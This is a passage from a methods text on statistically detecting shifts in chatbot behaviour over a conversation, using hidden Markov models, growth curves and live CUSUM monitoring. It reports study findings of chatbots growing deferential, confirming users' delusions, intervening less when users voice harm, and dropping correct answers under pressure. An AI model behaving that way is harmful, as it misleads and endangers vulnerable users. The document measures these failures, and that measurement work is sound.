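The analyst can also use score distributions with heavier tails than the normal. These make occasional extreme scores more probable within a state, so the model is less likely to switch states because of them. This is a better solution if the extreme scores are mostly judge errors.

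### Fitting the model

In practice the analyst has to estimate all of these numbers. The usual method is *expectation-maximization* (EM), which starts from a guess and repeats two steps:

1. Use smoothing to calculate how probable each regime is at each turn, and how many switches of each kind to expect.
2. Re-estimate the parameters from those results. Each regime's new mean is the average of all scores, weighted by the probability that the turn belongs to that regime. The new Aᵢⱼ is the expected number of moves from i to j divided by the expected number of moves out of i, including moves from i to itself.

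A round of EM never lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is only locally best. Numerical maximization has the same problem, so Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) used 150 random starting points for each fit in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*. The likelihood can also grow without limit if one regime centers on a single score and its variance approaches zero. Giving all regimes the same variance prevents this.

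On the example series, the first round of EM barely changes the means. But it changes the probability of staying in the low regime to about 0.83, because one of the six moves from a low turn leads to a high turn. The probability of staying in the high regime becomes almost 1, because the series never leaves it. The fitted model implies that the chatbot will stay deferential almost indefinitely, but the data can't be used to tell whether it would have returned to normal. An HMM fitted to one short conversation with one change is more complicated than a change-point model and does little more.

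### Sticky priors

A prior on the transition matrix can correct such extreme estimates. A *sticky* prior favors staying in the same regime. Fox and colleagues added one to the hierarchical Dirichlet process HMM, or HDP-HMM, which has no fixed number of regimes and infers from the data how many to use. Without the addition, the model tended to split one speaker into several redundant regimes and switch rapidly between them. In their version, the expected probability of staying in regime j is

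(αβⱼ + κ) / (α + κ),

where βⱼ is how common regime j is overall, α controls how closely each row of the matrix follows those overall frequencies, and κ is the extra weight on staying.

With two equally common regimes and α = 2, the expected staying probability is 0.5 if κ is 0, 0.9 if κ is 8, and 0.95 if κ is 18. The last two probabilities gave different answers for the lone 5.

With κ = 8, the prior also acts like data from earlier conversations containing nine stays and one switch from each regime. Adding the moves in the example gives staying probabilities of 14/16 (0.88) for the low regime and 14/15 (0.93) for the high one. These are much more sensible than 0.83 and 1, but they come mostly from the prior. With thousands of turns, the same prior would hardly affect the estimates.

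A single κ can be too restrictive. *Disentangled Sticky Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Model* (2020) points out that a strong sticky prior makes all regimes about equally persistent and also gives them similar patterns of switching. This is reasonable for speakers in a meeting, but less so for a chatbot that gives crisis advice for two turns and stays in a role for fifty.

*Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (Ragu and Jonelagadda, 2026) compared an ordinary HMM with a sticky one on 57 mock medical consultations. A small language model scored each utterance for how positive and how agitated it was. The ordinary HMM changed regime 21.11 times per consultation on average, and 56 percent of its regimes lasted a single utterance. The sticky HMM changed regime 5.33 times, and only 6 percent of its regimes were that short. The sticky HMM's average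 log-likelihood was only slightly lower, 44.19 compared with 45.61.

The prior made the regimes longer, as intended, but these results don't show that the longer regimes were real. To check, Ragu and Jonelagadda had GPT-5.4 divide each transcript into emotional phases, then compared the phase boundaries with the regime boundaries, allowing an error of one utterance. The F1 score, which combines the share of detected boundaries that are correct with the share of reference boundaries detected, rose from 0.266 to 0.302, a small gain for a fourfold reduction in switching. Agreement on which utterances belong together improved more, from 0.229 to 0.431 on a scale from 0 to 1.

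Even this evidence is weaker than it seems. The prompt told GPT-5.4 to mark only changes that would require a clinician to change their approach, so its phases were long, averaging 14.18 utterances, which favors any method that rarely switches. Judging by the average regime lengths, the consultations probably had about 60 to 70 utterances. With the allowed error, 21 boundaries could cover nearly all of a consultation that long, so the ordinary HMM might have got much of its score by chance. Scoring the same number of randomly placed boundaries would show how much.

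Analysts who score several behaviors at once may detect more regime changes than they would by scoring each one alone. In the same study, the sticky HMM changed regime 5.33 times using the text and 4.00 times using the speakers' tone of voice, but 8.05 times using both. Ragu and Jonelagadda attribute the extra changes to moments when the two signals disagreed.

### How many regimes

An HMM with K regimes, normally distributed scores and a shared variance has K² + K free parameters. That makes 6 parameters for two regimes and 12 for three, which equals the number of scores in the example.

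The AIC and BIC can choose too many regimes if the model is wrong in some other way. Pohle and colleagues showed this with simulated data containing two regimes. In each scenario they generated 100 datasets of 5,000 observations, usually with some feature that the fitted HMMs did not account for. The table shows how often each criterion chose two regimes. It includes the integrated completed likelihood (ICL), a variant of the BIC that favors regimes with clearly different scores.

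| Feature that the fitted HMM ignored | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| A few outliers | 0% | 30% | 58% |
| Switching probabilities that vary with the time of day | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Differences between individuals | 3% | 79% | 96% |
| Regime lengths with a typical duration | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Correlation between scores within a regime | 0% | 5% | 100% |

Conversations probably have all of these features. An analyst who finds four regimes in a chatbot's scores may therefore have found two regimes plus ordinary autocorrelation. ICL did best in the simulations, but mainly because the two regimes were easy to tell apart. It can merge real regimes whose scores overlap, such as mild and strong deference. Pohle and colleagues doubt that any automatic rule will work in general. They recommend also considering the purpose of the analysis, knowledge of the subject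 and how well the model fits.

Another option is to include more regimes than necessary and use a prior that leaves the extra ones empty. *Sequential Bayesian Learning for Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2023) fitted a five-regime model to data generated by three regimes. Two of the five were hardly ever used, and the model predicted the data as well as one with three. But the data came from the same kind of model that was fitted. With real conversations, the extra regimes could pick up features of the data that the model leaves out, as they did in Pohle and colleagues' simulations.

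The regime numbers are arbitrary, since swapping the labels "1" and "2" leaves the likelihood unchanged. This causes a problem called *label switching* when comparing separate fits or averaging over random samples of the parameters. If the labels swap in half of the samples, both regimes in the example will appear to have a mean of 3.5. Sorting the regimes by mean score solves this if the means are well separated. Ragu and Jonelagadda compared regimes with reference labels using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the greatest overlap.

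### Changing transitions and pooled conversations

The basic model uses the same transition matrix throughout a conversation. If a chatbot becomes easier to sway as the conversation grows, or whenever the user is upset, the analyst can let the probability of entering the high regime vary:

P(zₜ = high | zₜ₋₁ = low) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(a + bt + cuₜ)]),

where uₜ measures how upset the user's message at turn t sounds. Suppose the probability is 0.05 after a calm message and 0.3 after an upset one. The 5 at turn 7 of the example would then give a filtered probability of 0.83 after a calm message and 0.97 after an upset one. The same reply counts as stronger evidence of a change when a change was more likely to begin with.

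An upset user may also affect the score of a single reply without changing the regime. That effect belongs in the score distributions, because putting it in the transition matrix forces the model to switch regimes every time the user's mood changes.

Reliably estimating these extra parameters and how often regimes change requires data from many conversations. The analyst can fit one set of score distributions and transition probabilities to all the conversations, starting each from the initial distribution. Joining the transcripts end to end would create a false transition between each conversation and the next. With 100 conversations of 12 turns each, this would add 99 false transitions to the 1,100 real ones.

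Pooling conversations can make differences between them look like persistence, as it can with refusals. If half of the conversations score around 2 throughout and the other half around 5, the HMM will fit two regimes even though no conversation changed. The analyst should check how many conversations switch regimes, and give each conversation its own average level if levels differ a lot.

### Regimes that only reflect the task

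Because scores also depend on the request, an HMM may find topics instead of regimes of behavior. To test for this, the analyst can compare the decoded regimes with topic labels, or let the score distributions depend on the topic as well as the regime.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, took the second approach. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of benchmark tasks and kept the full history in the conversation. Each model had one conversation with BoolQ questions followed by RACE-H reading comprehension, and another with DS-1000 data science problems followed by MBPP Python problems. Each response was scored as right or wrong, and the probability of success depended on both the hidden regime and the dataset.

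They chose the number of regimes by fitting the model to the first 70 percent of each conversation and predicting the rest. One regime predicted best for Claude's coding conversation and GPT-5.2's reasoning conversation. They chose three regimes for the other two conversations, but the improvement was tiny. For Claude's reasoning, the log-likelihood of the held-out answers rose from −72.427 with one regime to −72.215 with three, which makes those answers 1.24 times as likely. Two regimes gave nearly all of that gain.

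The three regimes fitted to Claude's reasoning describe the conversation poorly. Their success rates were 95, 16 and 66 percent, and the probabilities of staying in the same regime from one question to the next were 0.978, 0.939 and 0.952. Under this model, Claude would sometimes enter a state in which it failed five questions out of six, and stay there for about 16 questions. In the long run, the fitted transition matrix would put Claude in the three regimes about 50, 23 and 28 percent of the time. That gives an overall success rate of 69 percent, which is inconsistent with the study's own estimate of 89 percent for the next reasoning task.

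The experiment with task order supports the same conclusion. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues shuffled Claude's recorded results and refitted the three-regime model. If the regimes had been real stretches of good and bad performance, shuffling should have destroyed them and made the results look independent, but the width of the 95 percent interval for reasoning reliability hardly changed, from 0.218 to 0.228.

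Most of the extra width in the HMM's intervals apparently comes from fitting three regimes, whether or not they exist. In the study's simulations, the HMM's interval was 0.146 wide even when the answers were independent, compared with 0.026 for the simpler model. The study instead interprets the wide intervals as a sign that models assuming independent answers are overconfident. Predictive performance was a much better guide to whether regimes existed. The HMM beat the simpler model by 21 units of log-likelihood on simulated data with real regimes and lost by 0.3 on independent data.

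Even a clear improvement in prediction wouldn't have shown that the conversation affected the models. Here too, the cause could be similar questions placed together. In a published excerpt from the coding conversation, two consecutive tasks both concern connected regions in an image. Shuffling the recorded answers can't separate the two explanations, because it breaks up runs produced by either cause. The analyst would have to give the model the tasks again in a new order and see whether the failures stay with the same tasks or the same positions.

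### Simpler models with visible states

If the behavior of interest is directly visible, such as whether an answer is correct, an ordinary Markov chain may be enough. Its states are the observed labels, so the analyst can estimate it by counting transitions, without filtering or EM. But every change of label counts as a change of state, so a single mistake by the judge creates two false transitions.

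He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, used such a chain for models that users repeatedly ask to reconsider. After each question they sent the same follow-up nine times, for example "Think again" or "Are you sure?". Let ℓ be the probability that a right answer becomes wrong and g the probability that a wrong one becomes right. Accuracy then follows

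aₜ₊₁ = (1 − ℓ)aₜ + g(1 − aₜ),

and approaches g/(g + ℓ). If ℓ is 0.10 and g is 0.05, accuracy will eventually reach one third, wherever it started.

He and colleagues estimated ℓ and g from 80 percent of the questions and predicted accuracy on the rest. They tested two models that are now old, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For math questions followed by "Think again", the prediction for the tenth turn was off by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points for Gemini. Gemini's error is large compared with the total drop in its accuracy, which was about 11 points. When they repeated the question to Gemini without a follow-up prompt, accuracy varied by less than 3 points, so the pressure to reconsider probably caused most of the decline.

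The predicted long-run accuracies need more caution. When asked "Are you sure?", Gemini started at 41.4 percent accuracy and never fell below 36.4 percent in ten turns, but its predicted long-run accuracy was 25.8 percent. That prediction assumes that all right answers are equally likely to change. If some of Gemini's right answers are stable and others are guesses, the guesses will change early and accuracy will level off sooner.

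Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, applied the same kind of chain to agreement between two copies of a model that start a debate on opposite sides. If b is the probability that disagreement turns into agreement and a the probability of the reverse, the share of debates in agreement after t rounds is

p(t) = [b/(a + b)] × [1 − (1 − a − b)ᵗ].

Across three open models and five datasets, this curve differed from the observed share by 7.06 percentage points on average, compared with 12.22 for a constant. A chain that also used the state before last had a slightly lower average error of 6.26 points. The constant is a weak baseline because every debate started in disagreement, so any rising curve would fit better.

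The curve describes a group of debates and gives little information about any one of them. The study also used a linear probe trained to measure agreement. Within individual debates, the probe's score reversed direction at more than half of the turns and didn't reliably follow what the models said. It rose smoothly only when averaged over many debates.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) extends visible-state chains to AI agents. It groups an agent's steps into states such as planning or calling a tool, and adds two final states, success and failure. From the transition counts, it calculates the probability of success within any number of steps. On held-out data from seven simulated agents, the predicted success curves were off by at most 5.3 percentage points. Because the simulated agents followed true Markov chains, this result confirms the calculations but doesn't show that real agents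 behave that way.

Its most useful contribution here is a check on whether the current state contains all the relevant history. The check compares the chain with one that also uses the previous state, and rejects the simpler chain if the other has a lower AIC. It rejected the simpler chain in all 15 simulated datasets where the previous state mattered, while a test based only on how long the agents took to succeed rejected it in none of them.

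Hidden regimes produce this kind of longer memory. Suppose a chatbot gives deferential replies 90 percent of the time in one regime and 10 percent in another, and stays in the same regime with probability 0.95. If we know only that the last reply was deferential, the next is deferential with probability 0.79. But the probability is 0.85 if the reply before that was also deferential, and 0.57 if it wasn't. A simple chain would predict 0.79 in both cases. If an analyst finds such a difference in real transcripts after adjusting for topic and for differences between conversations, an HMM is worth the extra trouble.

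## Modeling gradual change with growth curves

A *growth curve* describes drift by regressing score on turn number, with a separate starting level and slope for each conversation. Hidden Markov models and change-point methods instead assume that a conversation moves between distinct regimes.

### A starting level and a slope for each conversation

Let yᵢₜ be the score of conversation i at turn t. The basic growth curve is a *linear mixed-effects model*:

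yᵢₜ = (β₀ + u₀ᵢ) + (β₁ + u₁ᵢ)(t − 1) + εᵢₜ.

Here β₀ is the average score at turn 1 and β₁ is the average change per turn. The *random effects* u₀ᵢ and u₁ᵢ are the amounts by which conversation i differs from those averages. The model assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution and allows them to be correlated, for example because conversations that start near the top of the scale have less room to rise. The noise εᵢₜ has variance σ². The standard version treats the noise as independent from turn to turn, so any autocorrelation that the lines don't explain will make the slopes look more certain than they are.

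A straight line fitted to the example series alone rises from 1.5 at turn 1 to 5.5 at turn 12, a slope of 0.37 points per turn.

### Short conversations and extreme slopes

A slope estimated from a few turns is very imprecise. With n consecutive turns, its sampling variance is σ²/S, where S = n(n² − 1)/12. S is 143 for twelve turns and 17.5 for six, so halving the number of turns makes the variance about eight times as large.

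A mixed model compensates through *partial pooling*, which moves each conversation's slope toward the average slope. If ω is the standard deviation of the true slopes, and we ignore any information from the starting level, the pooled estimate is

w × (the conversation's own slope) + (1 − w) × (the average slope), where w = ω² / (ω² + σ²/S).

Suppose deference rises by an average of 0.1 points per turn in comparable conversations, with ω = 0.1 and σ = 1. For all twelve turns of the example, w is 0.59 and the pooled slope is 0.26. After only six turns, the conversation's own slope is −0.17, but w is 0.15, so the pooled slope is 0.06. This estimate gives 85% of the weight to the average from comparable conversations, which is sensible for six turns but could hide a real early change.

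To flag an unusual conversation, the analyst can divide the difference between the conversation's own slope and the average slope by √(ω² + σ²/S). In the example, this gives (0.37 − 0.10)/0.13, or 2.1. About 38 in 1,000 ordinary conversations would have a slope at least that far from the average in either direction. A common mistake is to divide the pooled slope's difference from the average by ω, which gives only 1.6. Pooled slopes vary less than true ones, so this makes unusual conversations look more ordinary than they are.

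The same slope is more than four standard errors above zero, so the conversation clearly changed, even though the change was only moderately unusual for its type.

### When the average drifts but no conversation does

Suppose every conversation jumps from 2 to 5, and the turn of the jump is equally likely to be any turn from 2 to 12. By turn t, a fraction (t − 1)/11 of the conversations have jumped, so the average score is

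2 + 3(t − 1)/11.

This is an exactly straight line from 2 to 5, although no conversation drifts. Giving each conversation its own slope doesn't solve the problem, because a line fitted to any one of these series slopes upward by 0.12 to 0.38 points per turn. A growth curve would therefore make every conversation appear to drift.

The variance between conversations can help distinguish jumps from gradual drift. If the scores jump at different turns, the variance is zero at turn 1, peaks at about 2.2 around turns 6 and 7, when roughly half the conversations have jumped, and returns to zero at turn 12. If the conversations drift at different rates from the same starting level, the variance keeps growing. In both cases, noise adds the same amount of variance at every turn. If the jump were large relative to the noise, a histogram of the scores at turn 6 would also show two clusters.

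The analyst can also compare how well a step and a line fit each conversation. In the example series, the squared error is 15.4 for the line and 8 for the best step, so if σ = 1, the scores are about 40 times as likely under the step as under the line. The BIC penalty for the step's extra parameter reduces this ratio to about 11.

That is fairly good evidence against steady drift over all twelve turns, but not against a gradual change over just a few turns. If the expected score is 2 through turn 6, 3.5 at turn 7 and 5 from turn 8 onward, the squared error is 10.25. The scores are only about three times as likely under the step model as under this one. One short conversation rarely provides enough data to distinguish a sudden change from one that took two or three turns.

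Adding up such comparisons over many conversations gives a clearer answer. But the search for the best step can fit noise, so the analyst should repeat the whole procedure on simulated conversations with gradual drift to see how often a step fits better even though the change was gradual.

Published averages seldom show whether a model's behavior changed gradually. Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*, had five models reply to the clients in real counseling transcripts. Passages of directive advice roughly doubled between turns 1 and 6. The models may have become gradually more directive, or a growing share of replies may have switched to giving advice. All five models also answered the same clients, whose messages probably changed as the sessions moved from introductions to problems. That alone could move all five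 averages in the same direction.

### Bends, ordered scores and yes-or-no scores

A piecewise-linear growth curve allows the slope to change at a turn k, called a *knot*. The average score at turn t becomes

β₀ + β₁[min(t, k) − 1] + β₂ max(0, t − k),

with slope β₁ before the knot and β₂ after it. The line bends at the knot but doesn't jump. An analyst who searches for the best knot has to allow for the search, as with the best split of a single series.

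For ordered scores such as 1 to 5, a *cumulative* model avoids assuming that the steps on the scale are equal:

P(Yᵢₜ ≤ j) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θⱼ − ηᵢₜ)]), with ηᵢₜ = u₀ᵢ + (β₁ + u₁ᵢ)(t − 1).

The cutoffs θⱼ can be any distance apart, so moving from 4 to 5 may take a much larger change in η than moving from 2 to 3. For yes-or-no scores, the logistic version is

P(Yᵢₜ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(β₀ + ηᵢₜ)]).

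A slope of 0.2 in this model multiplies the odds by e⁰·², or 1.22, every turn. In a typical conversation, a behavior whose probability starts at 10 percent would reach 50 percent by turn 12. If conversations start at very different levels, the average probability across them changes less steeply.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of model. Simulated users talked to six chatbots for 16 turns, moving from no distress to mild distress, moderate distress, and finally thoughts of harming themselves or others. Each conversation with a delusional user had a matching one in which the user was only distressed. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 2 for confirming the delusion and for enabling harm, and marked whether it directed the user to help. The study used cumulative models for the two scores and a logistic model for whether the reply directed the user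 to help.

At mild distress, a delusion multiplied the odds of a safety intervention by 1.62 compared with matching conversations without one. In the harm phase, this multiplier was 0.39 times as large, or about 0.63, so a delusion lowered the odds. These figures pool all six models, which behaved very differently. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened more when the user was delusional, while three smaller open models intervened less. In the harm phase, OLMo-3-7B intervened in 37.2 percent of turns without a delusion and 8.3 percent with one.

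These models aren't full growth curves, because time enters only as the phase of distress, and each persona and conversation has its own level but not its own slope. If conversations respond differently to rising distress, the p-values for changes between phases will tend to be too small. The harm phase was always the last four turns, so the fall in interventions could be a response to what the user said in that phase or a result of the eight or ten turns of delusional conversation before it. Aquilina and colleagues favor the second explanation, calling the accumulated acceptance of the user's premises "narrative debt", but they present it as a hypothesis.

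### Persona drift in 1,200 conversations

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller example of growth curves applied to language models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, 14 from each side, with every message counted as a turn. The study used two levels of ADHD intensity and six conditions: a control and five ways of reminding the model of its role.

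After every four messages, the same four models acted as judges and rated the student from 0 to 3 on each of 18 symptoms. They saw only the latest four messages and not the persona's instructions. The score at each of the seven checkpoints was the sum of the judges' average ratings for the 18 symptoms, so it could range from 0 to 54.

To choose a curve, Leins and colleagues first compared several shapes on the 200 control conversations. A straight line had an AIC of 8,893, and a logarithmic curve had 8,724. A piecewise line with a knot at checkpoint 2 had the lowest AIC, at 8,706. They placed the knot there because the first reminders could only affect scores after it, not because a search found that it fit best. A model with a separate average at every checkpoint had an AIC of 8,711, which suggests that the average score followed a nearly straight line after the knot.

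The slopes after the knot, shown below, are in points per checkpoint. Static reminders came after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6. Adaptive reminders came whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points or more from its checkpoint 1 level.

| Condition | Mean score, first checkpoint | Mean score, last checkpoint | Slope after knot | Reduction in decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminders | 27.5 | 7.6 | −2.39 | |
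| Static, short reminder | 26.9 | 10.9 | −1.86 | 22% |
| Static, full persona repeated | 26.3 | 13.2 | −1.56 | 35% |
| Adaptive, short reminder | 26.6 | 10.6 | −1.74 | 27% |
| Adaptive, full persona repeated | 26.2 | 12.9 | −1.47 | 38% |
| Adaptive, instruction about specific symptoms | 26.6 | 18.9 | −0.32 | 87% |

All five slopes differed significantly from the control's. Adaptive timing had no detectable overall advantage over a fixed schedule (p = 0.77 after correction), probably because most conversations would have crossed the 4.3-point threshold almost at once. Without reminders, the score fell by roughly 8 points between the first two checkpoints.

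The 87 percent reduction is large but may overstate how well the model stayed in character. A separate model wrote those instructions after seeing which of the 18 symptoms had changed, and the outcome was scored on the same 18 symptoms. The student could have learned to mention the symptoms on the questionnaire without becoming more convincing in other ways.

The slopes also hide a sawtooth pattern in the scores. When a static condition repeated the full persona between two checkpoints, the score rose by 0.82 points on average. Between checkpoints without a reminder, it fell by 5.19 points on average, though that figure includes the steep initial drop. A single slope of −1.56 describes neither the rise nor the fall well. The last checkpoint came right after a reminder, which makes the static slopes somewhat flatter than the underlying decline.

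Judge reliability was very high, partly because the scores ranged widely, from about 27 down to 8. The intraclass correlation, the share of variance in the ratings that reflects real differences between the segments, was 0.899 for a single judge and 0.973 for the average of four. Reliability among conversations at the same checkpoint would probably be lower. Also, the judges were the same models that had played the student, and no human ratings confirmed their scores.

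Each conversation had its own starting level and slope, but several fits were *singular*, meaning that the best estimate put a random-effect variance at zero or a correlation at exactly 1 or −1. This usually happens because the data can't support so many separate variances. When Leins and colleagues refitted the singular models without the correlation between starting level and slope, the average slopes hardly changed, so the comparison of conditions seems safe. The estimates of how much conversations differ are less trustworthy, and flagging an extreme conversation depends on them.

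The study didn't try a step model, and sudden collapses could produce exactly the same control curve. Suppose each student's score stayed at 27.5 until the model dropped the role, and then stayed at 6. If 37 percent of the conversations collapsed before checkpoint 2 and another 11 percent between each later pair of checkpoints, the average would fall by 8 points and then by about 2.4 points per checkpoint. The standard deviation between conversations would be at least 10.7 at checkpoint 3, compared with 7.7 at the first checkpoint and 6.4 at the last. Checking the spread at the middle checkpoints would be an easy first test for sudden collapses.

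### Comparing models with people

A change in a model's behavior during a conversation may be appropriate, so it can help to ask whether a person would have changed in the same way. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) compared eight models with human supporters from a collection of emotional-support chats. The simulated users' disclosures became more personal, less personal, or first more and then less personal. They found comparable human chats using dynamic time warping, which matches sequences that follow a similar course at different speeds.

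It then rescaled turn numbers to a common length and fitted polynomial curves. A *level* difference means that a model scored higher or lower than people overall, and a *shape* difference means that its scores changed differently over the conversation. All eight models scored higher than people on agreement with the user in all three courses of disclosure. The shape differed significantly in only two models when users opened up, but in seven when users became less personal and in six when disclosure rose and fell. For accepting the user's framing, the shape differed significantly in three, eight and seven models, respectively. The models seem to adjust less like people when a user steps back from a painful subject.

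The counts are weaker evidence than they appear. All eight models share one human reference curve, so an error in that curve would affect every comparison. The method also fits average curves rather than a separate curve for each conversation. Clustering the errors by persona or conversation corrects the p-values for repeated measurements, but doesn't show whether individual conversations followed the average. Rescaling makes the averaging trap worse, because a jump that always occurs at turn 5 ends up at different positions in conversations of different lengths.

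A separate experiment in the same study gives better evidence of gradual change. After users disclosed something very personal, 38 combinations of model and behavior differed from a baseline in which users stayed on shallow topics. After four more shallow turns, 30 of the differences were still detectable, and the median difference had shrunk to 58 percent of its original size. A change-point method might report a return to normal at one of those turns, even though the effect was fading gradually.

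### Groups of trajectories

An analyst may suspect that most conversations stay stable while a minority deteriorate. A *growth mixture model* represents this by giving each of several hidden groups its own average starting level and slope. If group g contains a share π_g of the conversations, the density of one conversation's scores is

f(yᵢ) = Σ π_g f_g(yᵢ),

where f_g is an ordinary growth curve with that group's parameters. Unlike the regimes of a hidden Markov model, the group never changes during a conversation.

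Growth mixture models often find groups that don't exist. In *Distributional Assumptions of Growth Mixture Models* (2003), Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran simulated skewed data from a single population, and the usual fit statistics tended to favor two groups. A mixture of two normal distributions can imitate a skewed one, so adding a second group improves the fit even though the population has only one.

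Scores from judges are often skewed because the scale has a floor or a ceiling. In the control condition of Leins and colleagues, the final scores had a mean of 7.6 and a standard deviation of 6.4 on a scale with a minimum of 0. A mixture model could easily split such scores into students who lost the role and students who kept it, even if the scores lay on a continuum. Four different models played the students, so some real groups would exist, but the analyst already knows about those and can include them as predictors.

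Before concluding that a hidden group exists, the analyst should simulate data from a single skewed population that resembles the real data and see how often the same procedure finds two groups. The evidence is stronger if group membership also predicts something that wasn't used to fit the growth model, such as user complaints.

### Conversations that end early

Real conversations differ in length, and their length may be related to the behavior. For example, when low-scoring conversations stop early, the average score rises with turn number even if no conversation's score changes. The mixed model handles this case well. It gives each conversation its own level, so its growth curve correctly shows no slope.

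More generally, the usual fitting method remains valid if the chance that a conversation ends depends only on the scores so far and other variables in the model. Statisticians call this *missing at random*. A user who leaves after a reply that scored 9 for deference causes no problem, since the 9 is in the data. But if users leave because of something the scores don't capture, and it also predicts later deference, the estimated slope will be biased. Analysts can't tell from the scores which of these is happening.

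One check is to estimate slopes separately for short and long conversations. If the slopes differ, a *joint model* can link the chance of ending at each turn to the conversation's estimated trajectory. This still requires an assumption about how conversations would have continued. A patient who leaves a medical study still has a blood pressure, but a conversation that ended at turn 12 has no level of deference at turn 20. The curve at turn 20 therefore describes something hypothetical unless the analyst limits the claim to conversations that lasted that long.

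Simulations avoid the problem by fixing the conversation length, as Leins and colleagues did, but they therefore can't show how the result would change if users left.

### Time to the first failure

Sometimes the analyst only needs to know when a chatbot first does something, such as give dangerous advice. If T is the turn of the first failure, the *hazard* is the chance of failing at turn t among conversations that have not yet failed:

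h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t).

The probability of reaching the end of turn t without a failure is the product (1 − h(1))(1 − h(2))…(1 − h(t)), where h is the hazard at each turn. A logistic regression can relate the hazard to turn number, topic or the user's mood.

Conversations that end without a failure still count in the analysis for each turn they lasted. Suppose 100 conversations begin, and before turn 6, 10 fail and 40 end normally. If 5 of the remaining 50 fail at turn 6, the hazard at that turn is 10 percent, twice the result of dividing by the original 100. This calculation assumes that users who left faced the same risk as users who stayed, which is doubtful if people leave when a conversation starts to go wrong.

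The hazard also shows whether the risk per turn is growing or failures are only adding up over more turns. With a constant hazard of 5 percent per turn, 46 percent of conversations will have failed by turn 12, although the chatbot is no more likely to fail at turn 12 than at turn 1. A chart of cumulative failures never falls, so it can look like deterioration when nothing has changed.

First-failure models ignore everything after the first failure, including recovery. They are also very sensitive to judge errors. If a judge wrongly marks 1 percent of harmless replies as failures, 11 percent of harmless 12-turn conversations and 63 percent of harmless 100-turn conversations will contain at least one false failure.

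### A formula for tipping points

In October 2026, *Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Are at Risk of Turning Bad* (Townsend, 2026) and other news articles described a study by Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University. The study appeared in the journal *Patterns*, according to Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system*. If such a formula could predict the turn at which a conversation changes, it would be strong evidence that behavior changes in steps rather than gradually.

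Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, represent text by a model's internal activations. C is the average activation vector of the conversation so far. B and D are the averages for six desirable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and six undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat". The main quantity is

x = C·(D − B),

which is positive when the conversation has a larger dot product with the undesirable phrases. In that case the formula predicts an undesirable reply immediately. If x is negative and B·(D − B) is positive, it predicts a shift after

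n* = [C·(D − B) / B·(B − D)] × exp[B·(C − B)]

desirable phrases. If both are negative, it predicts no shift.

However, n* counts sentences or phrases within the model's next response, not turns of a conversation. The main test used three questions, such as "Are vaccines dangerous?", and seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. The formula correctly predicted whether the shift would be immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases. Predicting this is much easier than predicting exactly where a delayed shift occurs.

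The reported p-value of about 0.0001 comes from comparing the formula's 19 correct predictions out of 21 with coin flips, but most shifts were immediate, so guessing "immediate" every time does much better than a coin. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, compare the formula with this constant guess, but only for an earlier version of the formula and six of the same models. The formula was right in 16 of 18 cases and the constant guess in 13. The formula's three additional correct cases are encouraging but few, especially with only three different questions.

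The formula can't show whether behavior changes suddenly, because it assumes two competing kinds of output. But it suggests how drift and steps could coexist. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) describes tipping as a *first-passage* process, which occurs when a moving quantity first crosses a boundary. The quantity x could drift for many turns while the replies stayed acceptable, then cross zero and produce an abrupt change. An analyst with access to a model's activations could fit a growth curve to x and a step to the scored replies, then test whether the curve predicts the step.

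The evidence from long conversations is less direct. The *Fusion-fission* study also analyzed 207,443 chatbot messages from the logs of 19 harmed users that Moore and colleagues had collected. The share of earlier content that was undesirable strongly predicted whether the next reply would be undesirable, with an odds ratio of 4.7. The odds ratio for an undesirable user message immediately before the reply was 2.7, and conversation length had almost no effect (1.04). Johnson and Huo say these results confirm their mechanism and are evidence against explanations based on length alone.

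As with the persistence of refusals, stable differences between conversations could produce much of the first association. The small effect of length is also only weak evidence against drift. If behavior worsens gradually, the share of undesirable earlier content rises too, so a regression that includes both that share and length could attribute the drift to the share and find little effect of length.

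## Detecting a change while the conversation is running

A live monitor tests the same conversation again after every turn, which gives it many chances to raise a false alarm.

### CUSUM from the likelihood ratio

Suppose the analyst knows the distribution of scores before the change, with density f₀, and after it, with density f₁. The evidence from one turn is the log-likelihood ratio

ℓₜ = log[f₁(xₜ) / f₀(xₜ)],

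which is positive if the score is more probable in the new regime. For normal scores with standard deviation σ and a mean that rises from μ₀ to μ₀ + δ, this becomes

ℓₜ = (δ/σ²)(xₜ − μ₀ − δ/2).

In the example series, μ₀ is 2, δ is 3 and σ is 1, so ℓₜ = 3(xₜ − 3.5). A score of 5 adds 4.5 units of evidence and a score of 2 subtracts 4.5.

If the change came at turn s, the earlier turns are equally probable with or without it, so they cancel out. The evidence by turn t is then ℓₛ + … + ℓₜ. The analyst doesn't know s, so CUSUM uses whichever starting turn gives the largest total, or zero if every total is negative. It doesn't have to try them all. Once the best total turns negative, any later run of high scores will look stronger without those turns, so the calculation can start again from zero:

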